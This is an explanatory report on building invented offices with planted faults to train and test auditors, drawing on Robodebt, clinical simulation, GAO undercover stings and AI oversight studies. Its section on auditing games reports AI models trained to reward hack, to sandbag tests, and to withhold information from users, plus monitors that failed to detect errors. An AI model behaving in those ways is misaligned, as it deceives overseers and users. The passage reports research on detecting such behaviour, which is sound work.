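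The safest way to plant such a fault is to draw up the facts of a sound case and then change as little as possible. The designers should choose the cases at random, so that the faults aren't all in one caseworker's files or in the cases with the largest sums. They also have to make every document consistent with the change. If the clerk never forwarded an appeal, the folder must not contain the Appeals Panel's letter acknowledging it.

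The unsigned model version needs more planning, because the designers can't assign it to randomly chosen records. If version 2.4 goes into use on the morning of 10 March and the service manager doesn't sign the register until early on 11 March, every recommendation made on 10 March is faulty. The designers therefore have to put exactly ten cases on that day and put the other faults on other days.

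Faults can also stand out by their style. If the prompt asks for a record with no reason in it, the language model may add a note that the reason is missing, or write a letter that looks more suspicious than usual. The prompt should therefore contain the facts of the case and no hint that anything is wrong. Similarly, if a model writes the sound records and a person types the faulty ones, reviewers may be able to tell the two apart by their punctuation.

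Subject matter can reveal a fault just as easily. If the only claimants who appealed were the ten whose appeals get lost, anyone could find them by searching for the word "appeal". So at Westmere, 43 claimants appeal. The clerk forwards 30 of the appeals, three claimants withdraw theirs, and the other ten get lost.

The three withdrawn appeals also make Westmere's records less tidy. Invented records are often too tidy, and if every sound record is perfect, anything untidy must be a fault. Westmere needs other harmless mess too, such as a misspelt surname or a phone note uploaded a day late. OrgForge creates mess deliberately. Its simulated staff chat about their hobbies and write more tersely under stress, and about 70% of the decisions they make in video meetings appear only in the transcript. It also leaves some customer emails unanswered and logs each one, so its designers can tell a deliberate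 omission from a missing document. Westmere's designers would likewise need to be certain that its ten lost appeals are missing on purpose.

Some kinds of mess would ruin the exercise, though. Real offices may use two computer systems whose clocks differ by a few seconds. If Westmere's did, case 121 would prove nothing, so the organisation profile should state that one system logs both the opening of a file and the confirmation.

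### Write the answer key and expect to correct it

The entry for case 121 might read as follows:

- Fault: confirmation before reading the file, contrary to SOP 4.1.
- Evidence: the two log entries at 14:26 on 19 March.
- Accept: the caseworker could not have read the file before confirming.
- Do not accept: the payment should have continued. The record doesn't settle that.

The answer key should also list the harmless oddities, with the reason each is harmless. It needs a rule for scoring findings that cover several records. For example, if ten records are faulty because version 2.4 ran for a day before anyone signed it off, a reviewer who identifies that cause in one sentence should get credit for all ten.

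Even a careful answer key will be incomplete. For example, Westmere's service manager both runs the AI system and approves new versions of it, so the approval isn't independent. A good reviewer might well make this fair criticism of the oversight design. But if the designers never noticed the problem, it isn't in the key, and a strict marker would count the finding as a false alarm. This would penalise the best reviewers most, because they find faults that the designers missed.

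Someone who did not write the scenario should judge every unexpected finding against the documents. If the finding holds up, it goes into the answer key, and everyone who has already taken the exercise gets a new score. Findings about the office as a whole belong on a separate list from the 40 faulty records, because the detection rate covers only records.

### Have outsiders try it

Designers know where the faults are, so they are bad judges of how easy the faults are to find. Three kinds of outsider can help, and each needs different instructions.

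Someone who has worked in a benefits office should read the folder for anything implausible, as auditors did for *FinancialAuditBench*. An experienced auditor should then do the whole exercise without help. If the auditor misses a fault, the fault may just be hard to find, but the designers should check that the folder contains everything needed to find it.

The third outsider doesn't need to know anything about benefits. The designers remove the parts that hold the faults from all 200 records, including the times, the reasons, the model versions and the appeals, and ask the outsider to pick the 40 records that seem most suspicious. Random guessing would find about eight faulty records. If the outsider finds fifteen, something in the style reveals which records are faulty, and the designers should rewrite the records before anyone takes the exercise.

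### Check the result against a documented failure

A folder can pass all these tests and still leave out what matters most. To check for such gaps, designers can list the warning signs uncovered by an inquiry into a real failure and look for the equivalent of each in their own files. The table does this for Westmere, using signs from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings.

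| Warning sign in Robodebt | Where it was | Equivalent at Westmere? |
|---|---|---|
| In 2014 government lawyers advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the law | Legal advice held by the department responsible for welfare law | No |
| In 2014 just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation | Analysis by the department running the scheme | No |
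| About 60% of people in the 2015 pilot did not respond | A draft brief that did not go to the department's head | No |
| A tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging was not enough to prove a debt | The ruling and an internal summary of cases | Partly: there are appeals, but no rulings |
| A compliance officer raised concerns with the department's head | An email of January 2017 | No |
| Consultants and outside lawyers produced critical findings | A report and a legal advice that nobody finalised | No |
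| Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014 | Informal meetings without minutes | No |

Westmere compares badly with Robodebt. All four of its kinds of fault involve staff not following the SOP, whereas Robodebt's main fault was in the procedure itself, as it was in the later unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments. A reviewer who had learned to find all 40 faults in Westmere might have looked through Robodebt's case files and seen nothing wrong. The comparison was also lenient, because Westmere's designers had borrowed their faults from Robodebt.

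Designers can fix this by adding papers about the office as a whole, such as pilot results, legal advice, tribunal rulings and staff complaints, and planting a fault there too. This fault should not change which case records are sound. If the legal advice showed that the whole suspension procedure was unlawful, for example, the 160 sound records would no longer be sound. A legal draft on a side issue, left unfinished for eight months with no recorded explanation, would work because it doesn't affect the case records.

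Real auditors also can't assume they have the whole folder. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017, officials first sent him new legal advice that supported averaging and held back the 2014 advice. When his office pressed them, they handed over the earlier advice with a false explanation of why the two differed. That April he reported that the scheme's rules accurately captured the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled him. Designers can imitate this by having Westmere's minutes mention legal advice that isn't in the folder. A reviewer who asks for it deserves credit, so the exercise needs someone to answer such requests.

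### What leaves no trace in the files

Some of Robodebt's causes were never written down. The government gave the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses appeared at its hearings (Tasmanian Times). The commission still found direct evidence of what had happened "so lacking" that it had to rely heavily on emails and briefs to explain its conclusions. Some of the gaps were deliberate. When a director asked about recording the scheme's possible risks, a deputy secretary reportedly screamed at her and told her "in no uncertain terms not to put it in writing" (Mulgan, *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, 2024).

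Pressure from above is the hardest cause to show in an invented organisation's documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission named four main factors behind the conduct of an official who misled colleagues about averaging. His branch knew very little about welfare law, it did not properly involve the department's lawyers, the timetable was unrealistic, and a deputy secretary put unreasonable pressure on staff. A designer could show the first three with a memo that misreads the law, an email chain with no lawyer on it and a set of impossible deadlines, but the pressure might appear only in what people remember.

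According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the Royal Commission had found that the responsible minister expressed a wish to avoid changing the law. The NACC accepted his sworn evidence that he had not. If two inquiries with the power to question witnesses can disagree about this, a reviewer shouldn't be scored on settling such a question from a folder of documents.

Pressure leaves indirect signs, and designers can plant them. In January 2015 an official reworded a draft brief on Robodebt, removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning". Westmere's folder could include two drafts of a proposal, with a paragraph about legal risk in the earlier one only. The key should give credit for finding that somebody removed the warning and that no record explains why, without requiring the reviewer to name who wanted it gone.

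For anything beyond that, the scenario needs people. For example, an actor could play one of Westmere's caseworkers and mention that the service manager reads out everyone's confirmation count each Friday, but only if the reviewer asks about a normal day.

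## Does practice on invented cases make people better at the real work of auditing?

No published trial seems to have tested whether practising on invented offices makes people better at auditing real organisations that use AI. The best evidence on practice with invented cases comes from healthcare, where people who practise on mannequins and invented patients usually do better on later tests than people taught in other ways. It is much less certain whether their real patients fare better. Research on training financial auditors is closer in subject, but weaker.

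### Four levels of evidence

Researchers often sort evidence about training with Kirkpatrick's model, which has four levels. For someone who has practised on Westmere, the invented benefits office, they would be:

- Reactions: the auditor found the exercise useful.
- Learning: the auditor scores better on a test, such as a second invented office.
- Behaviour: the auditor finds more faults, or raises fewer false alarms, in real audits.
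- Results: fewer real claimants lose money to wrong decisions.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. An auditor can enjoy a course and learn nothing from it, or report more real faults to managers who ignore them. According to *The Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Versus Patient-Based Clinical Education in Nursing* (Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues, 2026), healthcare studies consistently report benefits at the first three levels but document the fourth, results, much less often.

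### What the clinical trials measured

*Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook, 2023) combined 59 randomised trials that compared simulation with traditional teaching on the same topic. Doctors, nurses and students practised on computerised mannequins, in virtual reality or on computerised patient cases. The tests straight after training had to take place outside the simulator. Participants might sit a written exam, treat a real patient, or operate on a cadaver or a pig.

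The average effect was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.00. This effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 marks, an effect of 0.80 is a lead of 8 marks. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average participant in the simulation groups did better than 79% of the people in the comparison groups.

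That average combines two of Kirkpatrick's levels, learning (measured by written exams) and behaviour (measured by treating real patients). The effect was 0.55 on written knowledge and 1.16 on experts' ratings of work on real patients, cadavers or animals. Simulation therefore seems better at teaching skills than facts.

The results varied much more between studies than chance would explain, so a particular course could have an effect well above or below 0.80. For practising physicians, the group most like experienced auditors learning about AI, the estimate was 0.64, but the interval ran from −0.16 to 1.44, which includes no benefit. Computerised patient cases, which are the most similar to a folder of case records, had the largest effect, 1.28, but that figure comes from only seven results in studies of below-average quality.

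Traditional teaching may also be a weak comparison. Prothero and colleagues used a stronger comparison, teaching with real patients, in a review of 42 studies with 5,336 nursing students. Where simulation replaced teaching with patients, the effect in favour of simulation was 0.96 (21 studies). Where simulation supplemented that teaching, the effect was 0.82 (11 studies), though some of those students may have had more teaching overall. None of the 42 studies found that simulation did worse.

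The true effects are probably smaller. Eighteen of the studies were case-control studies, which don't assign students at random, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings are missing. Many of the tests were practical exams that colleges often stage with actors or mannequins, so students trained in simulation were used to that kind of test. Prothero and colleagues conclude only that simulation "may be as good as" teaching with patients.

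The largest study in their review supports that modest version. Hayden and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial with 847 US nursing students, replacing part of their clinical hours with simulation throughout their course. Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook say Hayden and colleagues concluded that high-quality simulation could replace up to 50% of those hours. A similar finding for AI auditors would be very useful, because few of them get much practice on real audits. But the nursing students still spent at least half of their clinical hours with patients, and an AI auditor may have no such experience to combine with invented cases.

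There is less evidence about results. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 sources. Medical teams that had rehearsed children's emergencies followed guidelines more closely and were better at taking urgent steps in time. The evidence that more patients survived was only suggestive, partly because survival depends on much besides the team's skill. The same problem would be worse for auditors, who can only recommend changes that others must make.

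### When the gain stays in the simulator

In a 2012 Canadian study, thirteen doctors in their first year of paediatric training used a simulator to practise putting breathing tubes into newborn babies. Their scores improved in the simulator but not in a real-life test. *Educational efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in neonatal resuscitation training* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 studies, and this was the only one that checked performance in real situations after training on a realistic mannequin.

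Thirteen people are too few to show that nothing carried over. But if the researchers had tested people only in the simulator, as most do, they would have reported a clear success.

An auditor might have the same trouble. At Westmere, a confirmation logged before the file was open proves a fault, because both times come from one clock. A trainee who learns to look for that pattern may accuse a careful caseworker at a real office, where the times come from two clocks that disagree. The trainee's score at Westmere would not help anyone predict this mistake.

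It is also unclear how long the gains last. In an Indian trial with 101 students, those who practised on a realistic mannequin knew more afterwards than those who used a simple one, but the difference had disappeared after three months. In a French trial with 12 maternity units, the trained units did better than the untrained ones after a median of 107 days. The French training lasted a month and the Indian training three days, which may matter, but the two trials compared different things.

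### What makes practice work

Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well the training is designed. Three features come up repeatedly:

- Trainees repeat the task until they reach a set standard, however long that takes. Educators call this mastery learning. At Westmere the standard might be a detection rate of at least 80% and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, on two new folders in a row.
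- Feedback comes promptly, and trainees then try again. For computerised patient cases, Xu and colleagues recommend sessions of at least half an hour, several variants of each case and instant feedback.
- A structured debriefing follows. This is a guided discussion of what the trainees did, why they did it and what came of it. An auditor who passed the early confirmation would explain what they had looked at and why it had satisfied them.

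Only four of the 15 newborn studies reported a structured debriefing with both trainees and instructors, so many of the courses may have left out this important step.

Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook found a larger effect when no clinical teacher gave instruction during the simulation (1.13) than when one did (0.60). The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, people may learn more when nobody steps in to help partway through, which would be a reason to hold feedback until the trainee has committed to an answer.

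Greater realism seems to help somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that realistic mannequins had an advantage over simple ones of 0.64 for skill and 0.39 for knowledge, though both confidence intervals nearly reached zero. Their advantage over traditional teaching was larger, at 1.63 for skill and 0.69 for knowledge. These figures come from different small trials, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from practising at all.

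Xu and colleagues advise educators to make a simulated task work as it does in real life, and to make people feel involved in it, before spending money on sophisticated equipment. An invented office therefore needs log entries that a reviewer has to piece together as they would at work, while a convincing letterhead adds little. Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook also cite evidence that realism may make beginners overconfident.

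### What financial auditors learn from invented audits

The study that comes closest to answering the question is unsafe to use. In *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?*, Lloyd Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2012) gave 369 experienced auditors a simulated audit with 15 planted warning signs of fraud. Beforehand, 143 of them spent 30 minutes learning about fraud risk, while the other 226 spent the time on general internal controls. The auditors with fraud training reportedly found significantly more of the warning signs.

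James Hunton, one of the fraud-training study's three authors, fabricated data in two other papers, according to a 2014 investigation by Bentley University, his former employer. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) describes the retractions that finding led to. Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions and quoted the university's report, which said that all of his research there "must now be considered suspect". These articles do not name the fraud-training study among the retracted papers, and reviewers at the American Accounting Association found no evidence that his co-authors on the association's papers knew of the misconduct. Even so, nobody should rely on the study's result until somebody else repeats the experiment.

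There is better evidence on how to give feedback. *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing* (2001) reports an experiment in which novice auditors learned to judge whether property valuations were reasonable. Some received feedback that explained the right answer, and some had to explain the reasoning behind a judgement themselves. Each method helped, and the two together helped more. Trainees at Westmere could do something similar with little effort by writing down why they passed or flagged each record before they see the answer key.

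*An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge* tested worked examples for teaching people to explain unexpected financial ratios, and how much the examples helped depended on what trainees already knew. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) point out that inexperienced auditors often lack the basic categories that audit decisions depend on, so they may not learn much from their first jobs. A beginner who can't yet tell a caseworker's mistake from a flaw in the procedure may get little out of 200 case records, so trainers should probably teach that distinction first.

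Much of the remaining research is about what students think. *Audit Workplace Simulations as a Methodology to Increase Undergraduates' Awareness of Competences* (2018) measured how a simulation changed students' views of the skills auditors need. *Emphasising the Usefulness of Simulations in Audit Education* (De Villiers) used focus groups with third-year students in South Africa. *An Exploration Of The Effectiveness Of An Audit Simulation Tool* (Zelin) followed one class of 22 students through eight weeks of simulated auditing, which is too small a sample for firm conclusions.

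| Level | Clinical training | Financial auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Common, but the two meta-analyses leave it out | *Audit Workplace Simulations*; de Villiers |
| Learning | Prothero and colleagues; the written exams in Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook | *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing*; *An efficient method*; Lloyd Bierstaker and colleagues, with suspect data |
| Behaviour | The tests on real patients in Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook; the Canadian study, which found no gain | No known trial |
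| Results | Limited evidence in Xu and colleagues | No known trial |

*Finding Fraud* (Felski, 2024) describes a teaching case in which students commit a fraud in an invented company's data, then look for their classmates' frauds. Trainee AI auditors could similarly plant faults in Westmere and look for each other's, and this exercise deserves its own trial. The trainees would learn how such faults arise, and the trainers would get a supply of new ones.

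### Auditing games with AI models

AI researchers run a version of this exercise called an auditing game. One team trains an AI model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The players look for failures in a model rather than an organisation. None of these games tested whether practice makes people better at auditing, but they show how well investigators find a planted fault and how the scoring can mislead.

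In the first well-known game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, the model had learned to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this. But the game included no models without problems, so it could not measure false alarms.

A later game included sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models. Two were sandbagging (performing worse on a test than they could) and three were sound. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With 80 more hours and stronger methods, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got three of the five wrong.

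The same team had already played a practice game with simpler models and learned its results. Their methods had mostly worked. The practice game clearly did not prepare them for a harder one, though this wasn't a training experiment, and a single team of three or four people can't prove much. Their opponents were also trying to fool them, which happens less often in a benefits office.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI system as the investigator and ran it many times on 56 models, which between them had 14 hidden behaviours. It found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably do better. However, it could submit ten guesses per run and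 succeeded if any of them was right, whereas a real audit that made nine false accusations and one true one would be a poor audit.

The success rate varied with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that helped with the easy models often made no difference with the hard ones, or made things worse. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools only on models trained in one way can create false confidence, because they may fail on harder models. They also suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than ones that develop naturally.

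*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar test in which an automated auditor had no list of possible behaviours. It often got the topic right but not the details. For example, it would report that a model cared about animal welfare, but miss that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. With one of the test prompts, it rarely cleared a model that had no hidden behaviour. Anyone writing an answer key also has to decide how to score partial answers such as "Something is wrong with appeals", which has the right topic but wouldn't help Westmere's manager find the ten claimants whose appeals got lost.

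### How practice can teach the wrong lesson

Westmere's faults follow a fixed pattern, which is a weakness in a training folder. One record in five is faulty, each faulty record contains exactly one planted fault, and there are ten faults of each kind. Trainees who work through a few folders like this may learn to stop reading a record after finding one fault, and to stop looking for a kind of fault after finding ten. In a real office, one file can contain three faults. Hundreds of others can contain none, which makes it harder to stay alert.

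Telling people what to look for can also narrow their search. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the AI investigator could read summaries of earlier automated tests of the model. With access to them, it found one hidden behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found another in only 37, down from 60. When it read the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. A human auditor who has memorised Westmere's four kinds of fault might well narrow their search in the same way.

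Trainees can also learn a technique without learning when to use it. Researchers quoted in Goizueta Business School's *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) found that auditors knew they could respond to higher risk by checking a larger sample, but apparently had not learned when that works and when they need to pick out particular transactions.

In the Westmere case, all ten records affected by the unsigned model version date from 10 March. A random sample of 20 of the 200 records would miss all ten about a third of the time, and a sample of 40 would miss them all about one time in ten. An auditor who compares the signature in the release register with the date version 2.4 went into use can find all ten at once.

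Trainers can prevent some of this by varying the folders. Some should contain no faults, some should have several in one record, and some should have a fault in the procedure itself. Nobody should tell the trainees how many faults to expect.

Scoring should also credit trainees for investigating an inconsistency, even when it turns out to be innocent. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices* advises managers to praise staff for doing this. Suppose a trainee notices that three of Westmere's appeals never reached the Appeals Panel, then finds that the claimants had withdrawn them. The trainee should get credit for checking and lose marks only for reporting the withdrawn appeals as faults.

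### What a fair trial would look like

A good opportunity for a trial may be coming. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for people who audit the leading AI companies, along with formal training, and suggest that academic researchers could be among the trainees. If such a course had more applicants than places, the organisers could draw lots and compare the two groups. The trial could run like this:

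1. Half the participants practise on invented offices, with feedback and debriefing. The other half spend the same number of hours studying the same failures through lectures and real inquiry reports. Equal hours matter because otherwise any extra teaching could explain the result.
2. Both groups then audit two new invented offices by different designers, one with unfamiliar kinds of fault and one with none. The markers don't know who had which training, and they record both detection rates and false alarm rates.
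3. Everyone takes a similar test six months later.
4. Participants carry out real audits, and a second auditor with the same access repeats each one without seeing the first auditor's findings.

Brundage and colleagues propose repeating audits in this way to check their quality, and measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A trial of training needs to measure more than agreement, since a bad course could teach everyone to miss the same thing.

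Real files have no answer key, but a second audit gives a rough idea of what the first one missed. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 real faults and the second finds 10, including 8 of the same ones. The second auditor has found two-thirds of the faults the first one found. If the second auditor finds two-thirds of all faults, there are about 15, and the two auditors have found 14 between them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everybody to see, as the unlawful cancellations in Australia were.

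The trial would need more people than many of the clinical ones had. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 divided by the square of the effect size. An effect of 0.8 requires 25 people per group, and an effect of 0.4 requires 100. The clinical estimates are probably too high and mostly come from tests soon after training, so it would be sensible to plan for 0.4 and recruit at least 200 people. There may not be 200 specialist AI auditors available, but internal auditors at banks, hospitals and government agencies could also take part.

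To measure results, the organisers would have to return to the audited organisations a year later and count how many of the confirmed faults had been fixed.

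## Can planted cases show whether an oversight design works?

A few planted cases can show that an oversight design fails, but showing that one works is much harder because it requires many varied cases and reviewers who don't suspect a test.

The closest precedent comes from medicine. In 2008, US government investigators invented a company, a product and an ethics committee, then sent the paperwork to the people who were supposed to reject it.

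### An invented company asks to experiment on people

Many medical experiments in the US cannot begin until an institutional review board (IRB), a panel of doctors, scientists and laypeople, has approved them. Most boards belong to universities or hospitals, but some are businesses that charge for reviews. Members of Congress suspected that researchers were shopping around for the quickest approval, so they asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes, to test the system undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the results.

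GAO first created a fictitious review board that used a mailbox as its office, and registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The board's president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, according to the record of a congressional hearing, House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012). A real company asked the board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The company's research coordinator later explained that the board was cheap and quick. GAO declined the request and destroyed the company's documents.

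GAO also invented a medical device company, which applied to HHS for an "assurance", a declaration that a research organisation will follow the ethical rules. Organisations need one before they can receive federal money for research on people. The application named the invented board as the reviewer. The law required HHS to consider whether that board was adequate, but HHS approved the application. Three employees were handling about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and they checked that the forms were complete but didn't verify the information in them. One congressman complained that nobody had noticed names like April Phuls or a town called Chetesville.

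The company then asked three real boards to approve a trial of Adhesiabloc, an invented gel. The plan was to pour a litre of it into a woman's abdomen after surgery. Two boards refused. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application, and the other asked for the diagram the researcher would use to record incisions. GAO's investigators gave up at that point because they didn't know enough medicine to invent convincing answers. A member of one board called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for a consent form a ten-year-old could read, and then approved the trial by seven votes to none.

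GAO's application contained several faults, and it is useful to score them separately:

| Planted fault | How a reviewer could have found it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the gel was safe | Read the application | Two boards objected, Coast did not |
| A false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the gel | Search the FDA's online database | Coast did not check |
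| A forged medical licence | Read the date: 1990, in a state that requires renewal every two years | None of the three boards questioned it |
| A company with only a mailbox for premises | Look up the address | HHS approved its assurance |

The two boards that refused also missed the forged licence, and might well have approved a safer product from the same unqualified doctor. Scoring only their decisions would not reveal this failure.

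The test also showed that each body was relying on a check that another might not have made, as the two Australian agencies did over the unlawful benefit cancellations. HHS officials thought that the later application for federal funding would probably catch anyone who lied to them. Representatives of one of the boards that refused told GAO that the company's HHS assurance number had made it look credible.

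### Coast's objections

Coast found out only after the committee wrote to it in February 2009, about four months after the approval. A small team then took three or four hours to establish that the company and the licence were fake. Coast reported the fraud to the FDA, and Kutz told the hearing that an FDA investigator had gone to a US Attorney about bringing charges against GAO's invented company.

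Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, objected that GAO had itself committed fraud, and Medical Device Daily (2009) reported his company's complaint that forging the licence broke Virginia law. He said no real sponsor had ever deceived Coast. A review board has to take some things on trust, but the worst fault in this application was that nothing in it showed the gel was safe, and Coast could have seen that without suspecting anyone of lying. According to the subcommittee's chairman, the doctor who led Coast's review had wondered whether the FDA clearance was real, but told his colleagues by email that this wouldn't affect his recommendation. The board's chair relied on that recommendation and voted without reading the whole application.

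Dueber also argued that the gel was based on propylene glycol, which the doctor knew to be harmless. Committee members replied that propylene glycol made up 2.5% of the product and that Coast didn't know what the rest was.

His better argument was that the regulations did not require boards to check licences. If so, the rules were partly at fault, and other boards that followed them would have had the same gap. Coast said it had since changed its procedures to check doctors' credentials, companies and FDA clearances.

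Joanne Less of the FDA pointed out that a product this risky should have gone to the FDA as well as to a board, a step GAO left out. The test therefore can't show that the gel would have reached a patient. But the false claim of clearance allowed the company to avoid a risk assessment, and a company willing to lie to a board might not apply to the FDA at all.

Planted cases can also be expensive for the organization tested. Coast said it had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and laid off at least five people. Dueber suggested that Congress should have called a conference of industry leaders, but a conference would probably not have revealed that board members voted on applications they hadn't read. FDA inspectors hadn't discovered this either, despite visiting Coast several times. They caught it misusing a fast-track procedure in 2008, but they usually followed only two or three studies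 through the files.

The harm to Coast grew after the hearing. On 14 April 2009 the company, which was overseeing about 300 studies, agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to let no new people join existing ones. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), the agency had found several violations in the handling of the invented study but had no specific knowledge that any earlier study lacked adequate protection. Several key customers still withdrew their studies, according to a company letter quoted in The Scientist's *Troubled IRB closes shop* (2009), and within days Coast announced that it would close.

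None of this shows how many other boards would have approved the gel. Even if GAO had picked its three boards at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%, and GAO instead picked boards with relatively light paperwork. Kutz admitted he couldn't say whether the results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg".

### When is it fair to deceive the people doing the checking?

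Some deception is hard to avoid, because people who know that a file is a test read it more carefully than usual. Hospitals face the same problem when they send actors to clinics to pose as patients. The questions are how little deception a test can use and still work, and who is harmed if it goes wrong.

GAO took some care in how it treated the boards. It withdrew its applications from the two that objected, and its written testimony called the boards IRB 1, 2 and 3, although Coast had already announced publicly that it was the target of a sting. But GAO was testing private businesses that had not agreed to take part, and it was doing so because politicians who wanted a hearing had asked it to.

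An organisation that tests its own oversight design can be much gentler. Westmere, the invented benefits office, could tell staff that planted cases will turn up during the year without saying when, and promise to use the results only to change procedures and never to discipline anyone. This is fair to staff and makes the results more reliable, because people who fear punishment will put their effort into spotting the tests.

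The office must also protect people outside the test. Planted cases should concern invented claimants, so that a mistake can't stop a real person's income. As GAO's experience with the US Attorney shows, someone needs a list of the planted cases and the authority to withdraw one before it triggers a payment or a police report.

### Invented people, real subsidies

GAO still runs undercover tests, and a recent one examined something closer to a benefits office. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results from applications for subsidised health insurance in the names of invented people. All four who applied for late 2024 received it, although their Social Security numbers had never existed. For 2025, the federal marketplace at first approved 19 of 20 applicants, and 18 still had coverage that September. Subsidies for those 18 totalled more than $10,000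 a month.

Some of the failures are easy to miss in the totals. The marketplace told one applicant that it had confirmed their income from the documents supplied, but GAO had supplied none. That applicant was one of two who applied with an insurance broker's help. In both cases the broker's software flagged the Social Security number as unverified, but the broker phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the application through. The marketplace needs a better check on income, but the check on the Social Security number worked and was overridden by somebody.

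GAO warns against generalising from its invented applicants to all enrolments, so it also examined real records. In the 2023 data it found over 58,000 Social Security numbers with subsidised coverage that matched death records, about 0.4% of the total. One number was used for more than 26,000 days of insurance in a single year, spread over more than 125 policies. Matches with death records can come from typing errors or mistakes in the death records, so they don't prove fraud. The invented applicants show that a false identity can get through, and the real records give a rough idea of how often something like that may happen.

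Neither of GAO's tests included honest applicants, so a marketplace that rejected everyone would have received a perfect score. If officials respond by demanding more documents, they can't use these tests to estimate how many eligible people will lose their insurance as a result.

### An alarm that rang for every file

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, the study of 120 invented bundles of audit documents, did include cases without planted errors. Each bundle contained ten related documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. The researchers planted a single error in each of 100 bundles. They used five kinds of error, including totals that didn't add up and dates in an impossible order, at four levels of difficulty. They also ran a clean version of each of those 100 bundles and clean bundles for 20 more companies, making 220 runs in total. Automated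 monitors tracked the AI system as it processed the documents, with no human reviewers involved.

The planted errors made no difference to the monitors, even though some were large and obvious, because the AI system was broken. The researchers knew this from the start. The system read every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare, so it passed everything.

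One monitor raised about 46 findings in every run. A test with only faulty bundles would have shown that it flagged 100% of them. The clean bundles showed that its false alarm rate was also 100%, so its alerts could not be used to tell whether a bundle contained an error.

A second monitor reported missing documents in all 220 runs. The researchers count this among their main results, but according to a footnote, the simulator had mistakenly counted hidden Mac files as documents and so expected 20 in each bundle instead of 10. These false alerts made up 220 of the 243 findings that the system passed to humans as serious. Designers of other simulated offices can make similar mistakes, and a monitor that flags them may look very effective.

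Four of the five researchers work for the same company, Reins AI, and they tested only one system with two particular defects, so their result doesn't show that monitors generally can't find errors. But it suggests planting a few blatant faults before any subtle ones. If Westmere's staff approve a suspension for a claimant with no payroll record, something basic is wrong, and there is no point yet in measuring whether they notice a twelve-second discrepancy.

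### Human overseers and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent AI from discriminating in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The same team's earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the study's design.

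The applicants for the invented jobs and loans were 528 real people in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took account of gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality.

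Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. They earned more if the applicant they picked was good at adding numbers or repaid more.

Without AI, the professionals leaned towards women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model, but the generic model turned it into a preference for men and increased the bias against Italians. The professionals followed both models' advice equally readily, but even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

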